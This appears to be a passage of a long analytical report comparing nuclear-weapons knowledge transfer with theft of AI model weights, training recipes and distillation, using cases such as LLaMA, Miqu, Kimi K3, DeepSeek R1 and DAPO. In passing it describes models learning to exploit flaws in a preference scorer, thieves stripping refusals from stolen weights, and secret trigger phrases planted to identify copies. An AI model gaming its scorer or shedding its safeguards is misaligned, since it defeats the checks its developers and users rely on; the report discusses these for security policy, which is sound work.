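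Dennis points out that amateur radio was very popular among technically minded American men between the wars. It taught a generation of physicists to solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults in electronics before they joined the Manhattan Project. No stolen file would have contained this background, but other industrial countries had plenty of people with similar experience.

More countries are taking an interest in nuclear power, and *Tacit Knowledge Networks and Nuclear Energy Aspirants* (Baxter, 2026) examines tacit knowledge in such countries through case studies from Southeast Asia and the Middle East. A civilian workforce would help a later weapons program both obtain fissile material and build the bomb, which makes it harder to tell afterwards which of the two had been the obstacle.

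### Slower, but not stopped

Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He thinks a country with enough time and money, a civilian nuclear program and a firm decision to build a bomb will be difficult to stop, and gives North Korea as an example. He thinks the delay still matters because it gives other governments time for diplomacy or economic pressure. He suggests that they should try to interrupt the learning as well as the supply of materials and equipment.

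This modest position fits the evidence better than the claim that a country without experienced people must repeat all the original work. It also fits Kemp's findings, since a skill that many countries can rebuild may still take each of them a few years to rebuild. But Dennis does not say how long the delay should be, so almost any slow program would fit his position. Fissile material and management could also explain much of the delay.

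The clearest test would be a determined country that had both a proven design and enough fissile material from the start, as Pakistan may have had from 1982. Any long delay after that would have to come from missing skill or bad management, but reports disagree about when Pakistan had a usable weapon.

Dates from inside a program would help more than the date of its first test. If the device was finished before its core, the limit was fissile material, and if the core was finished first, the limit was skill. Fissile material was the limit in Pakistan, according to the American estimate of 1981. Britain was late with both, and its team was still solving problems with its plutonium supply, castings and firing circuit in the last year before its 1952 test.

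A historian could try to separate skill from management by comparing the same staff and equipment under different leaders, as Hymans and his critics try to do with Iraq before and after 1987. Workshop records could show whether engineers lacked a fact that a better stolen file might have supplied, or knew it and still needed months of practice.

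## What does someone who copies a model's weights get?

Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can skip the training, whereas a country that stole a bomb design still had to produce fissile material and make the parts. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, names only two other things a thief would need: the computing power to run the model, and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. In practice the thief also needs software to run the model on particular chips, but much of it is free.

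### From a file to a running model

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write one token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights. This gives a score for every token that could come next. The computer uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights file holds the numbers for these multiplications in large tables. The architecture specifies the order in which the model uses the tables and what it does between them. RAND thinks an outsider might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and the sizes of the tables do reveal a good deal about it. Other details can't be worked out from the sizes. For example, *Kimi K3*, the description that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published with its largest model in July 2026, names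 a mathematical function that the model applies between multiplications, but tables of the same size would fit many other functions. An outsider could still guess the function and test it, because a wrong guess would probably produce nonsense or clearly worse answers. Someone building a bomb from an incomplete drawing had no test as quick or cheap.

The weights don't include everything the user needs to know. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with its earlier reasoning included in the conversation, so the user's software has to send that reasoning back with every new message. Someone who had only the weights might leave it out, get worse answers and not know why. This is the same kind of missing knowledge as the capacitor wire detail in Collins's laser study, and one sentence of documentation is enough to supply it.

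Serving software loads the weights onto the chips, divides the work among them and handles requests from several users at once. The chips need enough fast memory to hold the whole model, plus working space for each conversation.

### How big is the file, and what does it run on?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot stores most of them in half a byte (4 bits) each, so the file should take up about 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The difference probably comes from scaling factors that the 4-bit format requires and from parts of the model that Moonshot stores more precisely. At two bytes per parameter, a common format in training, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

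The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. It consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts, 16 of which run for each token. The chips still have to hold all 896, because the next token may use different ones.

Memory therefore determines the smallest machine that can run the model. Umans.ai, which runs open-weight models for paying customers, calculated the requirement in *Kimi K3 from day zero*. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of fast memory, slightly less than the file needs. Eight of the newer B300 chips have enough, with 2,304 gigabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the free serving program vLLM, gives eight B300s or eight comparable AMD chips as the easiest way to run one copy. Older chips also work in larger numbers. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), includes a setup with two servers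 of H200s.

A company could afford all of this, and a state could afford it more easily. On 12 November 2026, Spheron, a cloud provider, was renting out eight B300s from its spare capacity for $53.92 an hour, or about $470,000 for a year of continuous use. One such server can answer several people at once. In a deliberately demanding test, Umans.ai ran 16 requests together on eight B300s and got 552 tokens a second in total. At Spheron's price, that is about $27 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words).

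A public service needs many more chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for production use, according to Thunder Compute, another cloud provider. At the same rental price, 64 B300s would cost about $3.8 million a year. Umans.ai opened its own service with 16 but thinks a basic unit should have 32, with more units added as demand grows. So the number of chips a thief needs depends on whether the model is for a small team or a country's whole civil service.

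### What happened after two leaks

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week someone had posted them online. On 10 March the software developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest version on an ordinary MacBook. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions for less than $600. As academics they could get the weights from Meta, so they may not have needed the leak, but their work shows how easily outsiders could modify the model.

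The second case involved the French company Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was one of the company's older models and that a customer's employee had leaked it. By then users had run it, and the press was comparing it with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Within weeks other people had published altered versions.

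No stolen bomb design produced a working bomb within days or even months. But LLaMA and Miqu were easy cases for anyone who copied the weights. Meta had already published a paper on LLaMA and the code to run it, and the Miqu file came in a format that llama.cpp could open. Both models were also small by today's standards. Miqu had 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, so hobbyists could run it on their own hardware.

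### Running Kimi K3 without help

The release of Kimi K3 is a better test of what someone can do with a copy of a large modern model. Moonshot briefed selected companies in advance, but Umans.ai was not among them and had only the public download, which appeared on 27 July 2026. Umans.ai let its customers try the model that day and opened a full service within a week.

Umans.ai had no contact with Moonshot and still got a working model in a day, though its staff had relevant experience from already running several other large models. This is almost the reverse of what Collins found with lasers, where written sources alone were not enough.

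They also had indirect help from two free serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, which supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release. Umans.ai credits them for its quick start. The model's unusual architecture had forced vLLM's developers to redesign how their program stores and reuses earlier parts of a conversation, and vLLM (2026) explained in a preview that Moonshot had contributed code for this before the release. The companies with early access relied on the same developers. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* describes how Baseten worked with both teams on unfinished versions of their programs before it could generate any tokens. Contact with the model's makers therefore mattered, but a few programmers could put what they learned into software that everyone else downloaded.

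A thief who took a secret model with a new architecture would have to adapt the serving software without this help. Outsiders can do at least some of that work. After Moonshot published a fast program for one part of Kimi K3, an independent developer, Shikhar Mishra, rewrote it to run better on an older type of chip, and vLLM adopted his improvements. But he started from Moonshot's working version. Neither the leaks nor the release of Kimi K3 shows how long a team would need starting with only the weights.

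Running a model well takes more skill than just getting it to run. The first setup that Umans.ai tried could safely handle only two long automated tasks at a time. A different arrangement of the same 16 chips had roughly ten times the capacity. On another server, changing one setting cut the longest pause in the model's output from about 22 seconds to just over one second. The company found these improvements by trial and error in about a week and published its settings and measurements, so the next operator can copy them. A thief whose staff had never run a large model would waste some expensive chip time, but would hardly need years to learn.

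### Is the copy complete?

A copy of the weights gives the same answers as the original if the thief runs it in the same way. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the weights are only the centre of an AI system. Other software gives the model tools, breaks up long tasks, or has it spend more computation on a difficult question. A thief who copied only the weights would have to replace this software.

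Coding agents are programs that let a model edit files and run commands. For software engineering, at least, the developer's own agent seems easy to replace. Moonshot recommends its own for Kimi K3, but on one test the model scored 67.5 with Moonshot's agent and 67.3 with a simple one that other people had written. On a second test, it scored 72.9 with Moonshot's agent and 73.7 with one from Anthropic, a rival company. These scores suggest that most of the ability was in the weights. A closed model might lose more without its developer's agent, because Moonshot had good reason to make an open-weight model work with other people's tools.

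A shortage of chips is a more serious limit. The thief has the same model as its owner but perhaps only a hundredth of the owner's capacity to run it. The shortage matters little for a single task, such as searching a program for security flaws, but a great deal for a country that wants to run thousands of copies at once.

A stolen copy also misses later updates. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training raised the coding and cyber defence scores of Large 4, Mistral's largest model, before the company published its weights in October 2026. A copy taken before that training would have been weaker. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, in early November, according to *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog that an AI writes. Kimi K3 had then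 been available for just over three months.

Someone who copies a model's weights mainly lacks the ability to train the next model. Weights are the result of training and contain very little about how the developer chose the data or which experiments failed. NVIDIA lists the size of Kimi K3's training data, and the methods of collecting and labelling it, as undisclosed. Withholding such details is normal even for companies that give their weights away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe.

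Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that Kimi K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2, and credits the new architecture and better training methods and data. Someone who copies the weights can study the architecture, but the training methods and data don't come with the file. They can still train the copied model further, as the Stanford group did with LLaMA, or use its answers to train a smaller one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as "immediate, deployable capability", whereas algorithmic insights can improve one model after another.

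### How quickly does a copy lose value?

One measure of a copied model's value is the cost of training an equally good one from scratch, which falls as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls about sixfold a year, which means halving in under five months. The table shows how much of the original computing power a developer with up-to-date methods would need to match the copied model.

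| Time since the copy | If the need halves every eight months | If efficiency rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 59% | 41% |
| One year | 35% | 17% |
| Two years | 13% | 3% |

If a model took $100 million of computing to train, a developer who knows the newer methods could therefore match it two years later for about $3 million to $13 million, even if chips got no cheaper. A thief who doesn't know those methods would find the model harder to replace, so the copy would keep its value to them for longer.

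Another measure of what the thief gains is how long they would otherwise have to wait to get an equally good model for free. Mozilla estimates from data on the length of tasks models can complete that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4.4 months, and quotes a figure of four months from the research group Epoch AI. By these estimates, a thief who copied the best closed model on the market would be about four months ahead of anyone who waited for an open one. This is an average, and open models could take longer to catch up in a particular skill. It also leaves out models that companies have trained but not released, which may be further ahead.

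The copy also falls behind the newest closed models. According to Mozilla, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every five and a half months. If that continues, after one year the newest models will handle tasks more than four times as long as the copy can.

What a stolen model can do does not change as newer models appear. If it could help someone commit a crime on the day of the theft, it could give much the same help a year later. That help might achieve less by then, because defenders with better models would have had time to fix the weaknesses it could find. For most commercial and military purposes, though, the copy becomes less useful as rivals' models improve. The American bomb design that Fuchs passed on in 1945, by contrast, was still well worth copying in 1949.

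### The comparison with a finished bomb

The closest nuclear counterpart to stealing a model's weights is stealing a complete weapon. In both cases the thief skips the most expensive step, because a finished bomb already contains its fissile material and the weights already contain the results of training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to RAND.

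But a bomb can be used only once, so a state that stole one would have to think hard about when to use it. To get a second, it would have to steal another or learn to build one. A thief can run stolen weights as often and for as long as they like, on as many chips as they can find. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the thief could sell it to several buyers and still have it.

A company whose weights someone copies still has them and may never find out, whereas a country that loses a bomb has one fewer, will probably notice, and may get it back. Even if the company discovers the theft, it can't be sure that it has destroyed every copy, which is why RAND calls the known leaks irreversible. Public use of the stolen model might expose the thief. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a special way to a secret phrase, then try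 the phrase on a suspicious service.

The two thefts also differ in what the thief can learn. Someone who stole a bomb could take it apart to see how its makers had solved engineering problems, and a sample of its materials might reveal something that even the makers had not noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank. Someone who copies a model's weights can learn its architecture and study how it behaves, but nobody can read the training recipe directly from the weights.

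Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, finds the nuclear case encouraging. Nobody has attacked San Francisco or New York with a stolen nuclear weapon, which he attributes largely to the billions of dollars governments have spent guarding their bombs. He accepts that bombs mostly sit in storage while people use AI models constantly, but replies that a deterrent also has to be ready for use at any moment. His comparison supports the idea that strong protection is possible. It is less useful for judging how often that protection would have to succeed, because a single copy of the weights is enough to supply every later user.

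### Is weight theft the main danger?

RAND's 2024 study calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. It argues that they combine everything that is hard to get, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. A rival would need all of these to reproduce the weights, while a thief could use a copy without restrictions or monitoring. RAND chose to study weights both because their theft would do the most harm and because they are easier to protect than the alternatives, such as the model's architecture. The weights file is very large, and few of the people who work with a model need to read it directly. Many of them need to know the architecture, which an engineer could memorize.

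Brundage agrees that protecting weights should come first. He thinks algorithmic secrets are valuable only because they help people make better weights or get more out of the ones they have, and he expects that trying to protect most of these secrets would cost too much.

Banerjee is more doubtful about what a thief would gain. He argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. He also expects the thief to learn little about how to do AI research. He thinks buyers would pay less if free models were only a couple of months behind, and evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. Mozilla reported in September that the best open-weight model was within a few points of the best closed one on a widely used index of ability, and was much cheaper.

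He still thinks theft would matter in some cases. A thief could train a stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then use it for surveillance or weapons development. A thief could also take an unreleased model, which would be most valuable if it sped up AI research.

People can already remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. A stolen model therefore adds to the danger only to the extent that it can do harmful things that the best open-weight model can't. For a model already on sale, that extra danger may last only a few months before open-weight models catch up. An unreleased model could be much further ahead, and outsiders would have no good way to tell by how much.

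A rival may also have less reason to steal a model's weights if it can get most of the model's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Brundage replies that people sometimes overstate what distillation can do. Even if the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, which he did not think anyone had conclusively shown, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. Distillation also requires access to the model's answers, so it is of little use for copying a model that a company keeps to itself.

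## Can a training recipe be reproduced without the people who wrote it?

Someone who steals a training recipe has to work out for themselves whatever it omits. There is more direct evidence of how hard this is for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI companies publish parts of their recipes and other groups openly try to reproduce the results.

### The parts of a recipe

A recipe has at least five parts. The idea is the general method. The settings are numbers that engineers choose, such as how much each step of training may change the model. The data consists of the training examples and the rules for selecting them. The software runs the training on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. The fifth part is the judgement people need to notice when a run is going wrong and decide what to do. The table shows roughly where each part is likely to appear.

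| Part | Published paper | Developer's internal files |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Usually | Yes |
| Settings | Some | Nearly all |
| Data | Often only a description | Yes |
| Software | Sometimes | Yes |
| Judgement | Rarely | Partly, in logs and messages |

A failure to reproduce a paper is therefore weak evidence that a thief would fail too. The authors may have held something back, as the Canadian laser builders did, and a thief might have found it in the developer's files. Having the code seems to help in particular. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes an attempt to repeat 22 AI studies. The attempt succeeded for six of the seven studies whose authors had shared both code and data, and less often for those whose authors had shared only data. The sample was small and left out studies that needed special hardware, so the result may not apply to the largest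 models.

### Small insights and large pipelines

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some algorithmic insights can be explained in a few sentences of ordinary conversation, while others, such as a custom training pipeline, take tens of thousands of lines of code. Experts at a workshop that RAND held in May 2025 thought that even a major insight could leak through an overheard phone call. One example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The RAND researchers see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

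An insight that is easy to explain may still be hard to use. The RAND researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had learned the method before it was published could have used it to improve every language model they trained, but only if they had the means to train one.

A large pipeline is harder to steal, but its code already contains many decisions that the thief would otherwise have to make. In that respect it is more like the PCR machine than a bomb design, although software written for one company's chips and network may need a lot of work before it runs on another's.

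### What DeepSeek published about R1

DeepSeek provided a good test of a small insight when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the training, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which it later expanded. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek shared more detail than usual, but not the training data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to repeat the work, reports that many of the settings were missing too.

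The central method has the name GRPO and is simple to describe. The model attempts the same problem several times (16 in DeepSeek's case), and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt gets a score, for example 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

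If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the group average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, and repeats this with new problems for thousands of steps.

### How ByteDance closed the gap

Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result from this description (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had reported that its own training brought this model to 47 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The ByteDance team's plain version of GRPO reached only 30 percent.

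The team then looked for what was going wrong and added fixes one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 score (percent) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported result | 47 |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Give unlikely tokens more room to become likely | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, so that long answers count for more | 42 |
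| Drop problems that the model always or never solves | 50 |

Most of the faults are easy to understand once someone has pointed them out. The plain version, for example, penalized the model for any answer that ran past the length limit, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. The last fix follows from the formula, because if all 16 attempts at a problem are right, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. As the model improved, it got all 16 attempts right on more problems, so it learned from a smaller share of each batch. How much each fix helped probably depends on the order in which the team added them.

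DeepSeek had evidently met at least one of the same problems. GRPO limits how much a single update can raise a token's probability. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a 1 percent chance can rise to only 1.2 percent, which discourages the model from trying anything new. The ByteDance team raised the setting to 0.28. DeepSeek disclosed in the expanded version of its paper that it had used 10 in the first stage of R1's training, which would let the same token rise to 11 percent, and called the setting crucial. Both teams concluded that the usual limit was too tight but chose very different values. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that people who fill gaps in instructions will fill them differently, although here the copy performed at least as well as the original.

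*DAPO* is dated 17 March 2025, eight weeks after the release of R1. The team may have started earlier, so eight weeks is only a rough guide to how long the work took.

### Was the missing knowledge tacit?

The experiment gives some support to the view that documents are not enough. ByteDance's engineers understood the published method and had the same starting model, but their first attempt scored less than two thirds of what DeepSeek had reported. Yu and colleagues cite several other groups that had similar trouble. They also warn that small changes in data or settings can greatly change the result, and that changes they had good reason to think would help often did not.

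But the team overcame the problem in weeks, apparently without any help from DeepSeek, and got a slightly better score after half as many training steps. Each fix fits in a paragraph or an equation, so the missing details were explicit knowledge that DeepSeek had left out, much like the Iranian assembly fault. Finding them took skill, but ByteDance already employed people who had it. The team then published its code and data, so the next group didn't have to find the fixes again.

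A thief would probably have had an easier time than ByteDance, because DeepSeek's training code must have contained the settings it used, and copying the code would have avoided at least part of the gap. But ByteDance repeated only a small experiment. The full R1, which DeepSeek trained from its much larger model, scored 79.8 percent on the same competition. We also can't infer much from the result about how a less experienced team would have done.

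### Judgement during a run

Some decisions come up only during training. The best-documented case is still Meta's attempt to match GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in 2020 without releasing its weights. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of the same size, 175 billion parameters, trained largely with OpenAI's published settings. Meta also released the logbook its engineers kept.

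Much of the trouble came from hardware. The run used 992 chips for about two months, during which the engineers had to restart it by hand at least 35 times and took more than 100 machines out of service. They ran a series of diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines.

The training itself also caused trouble. Engineers track the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text and should fall as training goes on. Several times it shot up instead. The team found that it could recover by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continuing with smaller steps, but it had to decide which copy to use. The engineers noticed that two other measurements tended to go wrong at about the same time as the loss, so they chose copies from before this happened. They also tried a different training algorithm, saw progress stall, and switched back.

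OpenAI's settings did not cover any of this, so the recipe was incomplete. Meta's engineers used their own judgement, and their model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tests and did worse on three. Its training had about a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint because of newer chips and more efficient software.

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models trained in Europe, notes that developers have rarely released complete logbooks like Meta's. Readers can't predict from a logbook what will go wrong in the next run, but they can learn useful habits, such as which measurements to watch and how far to rewind training after a failure.

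Rescuing a run may have become less important since then. A Japanese project, *LLM-jp* (2024), still described dealing with a rising loss as basically trial and error, though it resolved every case it met. DeepSeek reported the same year that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, without ever having to go back to an earlier copy. Better methods may have removed some of the need for judgement. DeepSeek's engineers may also have used their judgement earlier, in the trial runs before the main one.

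Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced R1, gives engineers new things to watch. DeepSeek credits three people by name with overseeing the final training phase and monitoring how the model changed. ByteDance's team has written down part of this skill. The team tracks the length of the model's answers and how varied its choices are. Too little variety means the model has stopped exploring, and too much produces gibberish. The team found that a slow increase in variety worked best, and warned that a rising score on the training problems was often a poor guide to performance on new ones.

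A recipe can also record a judgement as a number without the reasoning behind it. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used a model of human preferences to score some of the answers, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that with more steps R1 learned to exploit flaws in the scoring while its real performance fell. A thief who found only the number 400 in a settings file could copy R1's training, but would not know whether the number suited a different model. Pakistan's engineers had the same difficulty with Khan's drawings, which gave tolerances without the reasons for them.

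### How complete are the open recipes?

Some developers try to publish everything. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes how one such project trained a model with 65 billion parameters (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The team had hardware problems almost every week, and the failure of a single chip would stop all 480. It kept four spare machines ready and saved the model 360 times so that it never lost much work. An engineer who has never trained a large model could copy these precautions.

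It is harder to say whether outsiders can match the results of such a recipe. Repeating a large model's full training costs millions of dollars and yields a model that already exists, so few groups have a reason to do it. Most of the evidence comes from cheaper training that starts from an existing model, as in the ByteDance experiment. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that groups using fully public data and procedures similar to DeepSeek's reached comparable performance within about a hundred days of R1's release.

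The data is usually the largest gap. DeepSeek's expanded paper is among the more detailed recipes for a leading model of its time, and includes the settings for each stage and the hours of chip time used. But the company did not release the roughly 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune R1. Mozilla's survey of open releases suggests that withholding such data was still normal in 2026. Other groups have had to assemble their own examples, and the survey describes how in enough detail for others to follow. One group had been discarding three quarters of its examples because a simple program could not recognise many correct answers. When it used a small language model as the checker instead, it could keep 73 percent of them.

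### What the $5.6 million left out

Many people took DeepSeek's low costs as a sign that anyone could now train a leading model cheaply. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That is believable for a single run, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million hours from the size of the model and its training data. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost only another $294,000.

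But DeepSeek stated plainly that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, not the earlier research or the trial runs that tested different architectures, methods and data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the company uses its hardware for many projects, but they show that the final run can be a small part of total spending.

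A thief with a perfect recipe would spend roughly $5.6 million to carry it out on rented chips and would save the cost of the research. If the recipe has gaps, the thief has to pay for some of the trial runs again, as ByteDance did on a small scale. Stealing the records of failed experiments, which papers usually leave out, would save more by showing the thief what not to try.

### Knowing that it can be done

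Other companies imitated the first reasoning model without having its recipe. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and kept the details of its training secret. Google and Alibaba had their own reasoning models by the end of the year. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot AI published Kimi k1.5. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, about the same as the 79.2 percent OpenAI had reported for the December version of o1.

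OpenAI could not sell o1 without showing everyone that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore cite the concept of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. The hydrogen bomb is a close parallel, because the first American test showed later countries that one was possible.

Four months probably understates the work. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and other companies may have been working on similar ideas. Nobody knows when they would have succeeded without OpenAI's example, and the same is true of the Soviet Union's bomb without its spies.

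R1 gave imitators more information than o1 had. DeepSeek showed that a fairly simple method was enough. In one version of the experiment, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without any human examples of reasoning, using little more than an automatic check of the final answers. DeepSeek also explained that it had not used a neural network to grade the reasoning because models tend to learn to exploit such a grader. Other teams could therefore start with the simple method and skip the neural grader.

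A published score is useful in itself because it helps other teams recognize when their reproduction has gone wrong. ByteDance's team knew that DeepSeek had reached 47 percent, so when it got only 30 percent, it could be fairly sure that something was wrong and that the fault was worth looking for. Without DeepSeek's score, it might have accepted 30 percent as the best the method could do with a model of that size. The Glasgow physicists who measured sapphire had the same advantage because they knew the figure the Russians had obtained.

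### Distillation

A developer can distill a strong model without having its recipe or weights. The developer collects a large set of problems, has the strong model (the teacher) answer them, discards answers that fail a check, and trains a weaker model (the student) to imitate the rest. If the teacher's reasoning is visible, the student learns from it as well as from the final answers.

DeepSeek tried both routes on Qwen2.5-32B, the model that ByteDance used. The model scored 47 percent on the AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6 percent, not far below R1, after training on R1's answers. The second recipe was also much simpler, with two or three passes over about 800,000 examples at ordinary settings.

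The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists two outside groups that got the same result with a model of this size. One trained on 1.4 million examples, many with reasoning from R1, and scored 72.7 percent. The other used fewer than 80,000 examples and scored 73.0 percent. A third group, LIMO, reached 57.1 percent with just 817 carefully chosen examples. These came partly from human experts and other models, so its score wasn't due to R1 alone. But all three groups found it easier to copy R1's output than to repeat DeepSeek's training.

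These scores may overstate how much ability passes from teacher to student in general. They come from mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers, and most of the public data sets consist mainly of mathematics and programming. Only two of the groups in the survey, LIMO and the one that scored 73.0, reported properly checking that their training data did not include problems from the tests. The student must also be a capable model already, which someone had to train.

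Distillation works best when the teacher model's reasoning is visible, and R1 was an unusually convenient teacher because it shows its reasoning to anyone. Developers who try to hide their models' reasoning may not always succeed. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in one of OpenAI's systems that let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

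### The American accusations

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using intermediaries that hid who was sending them. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and say it shortened development. They also say it made DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading, because the figure left out the true cost of the data.

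The billions of tokens that the agencies describe would be almost nothing in the first stage of training, where DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3, but they could matter a great deal in the later stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, which came to about 4.3 billion tokens, and the same set was enough to bring a much smaller model close to R1 in mathematics.

It is less clear that distillation explains R1. The agencies list American models that DeepSeek used to train "R1 and V3" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Several of them, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, did not exist when R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 did not appear until that August. DeepSeek could have used these models for later updates, but not for the original. The abilities on the list are also mostly ones such as legal work, writing and answering questions, whereas R1 was best known for mathematics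 and programming.

DeepSeek gives a different account in its expanded paper. It says it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add answers from OpenAI's models. It concedes that some of the web pages contained many such answers, so the model may have learned from them indirectly. It also says that the examples of reasoning it used to fine-tune R1 came from an earlier version of R1. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders can't check it without the training data. But ByteDance's experiment makes the account more plausible by showing that another team could get strong reasoning from the same kind of training with only problems and their correct answers.

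The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, some of K3's ability in areas such as software engineering may come from Claude. But Moonshot could not have learned from Claude's answers how to design K3's architecture or train such a large model. A company that relies on distillation still needs engineers who can do that work, and it needs continued access to a better model to keep improving this way.

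## Can AI models supply the skill that documents leave out?

ByteDance's engineers needed several weeks to work out the details missing from DeepSeek's description of R1. AI agents can also run experiments, read the results and change the code, so a capable one might fill such gaps for a thief with few experienced staff. Researchers measure this ability by asking agents to reproduce a result from a description of the work.

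### Two tests from 2025

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on a public competition. Contestants try to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, and they published the code for each new record.

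The researchers gave an agent the code behind one record and asked it to match the next. In some trials the agent received only that code. In others it also received a description of the improvement as plain text, a short paper, or pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that people can read but computers can't run. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovered. If one record took ten minutes and the next took eight, an agent whose version took nine would score 50 percent. The table gives average scores over 19 records for OpenAI's o3-mini, generally the best of the four models tested, in the setup that gave the highest score.

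| What the agent received besides the old code | Speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 20% |
| Plain text | 17% |
| Short paper | 25% |
| Pseudocode | 43% |
| All three | 46% |

More disclosure helped, especially when it was close to code. But even with all three descriptions, the agent recovered less than half of the speed-up. People had checked that the descriptions were correct, so missing information can't explain much of that shortfall. The models of the time often could not turn good instructions into working code. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single description than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

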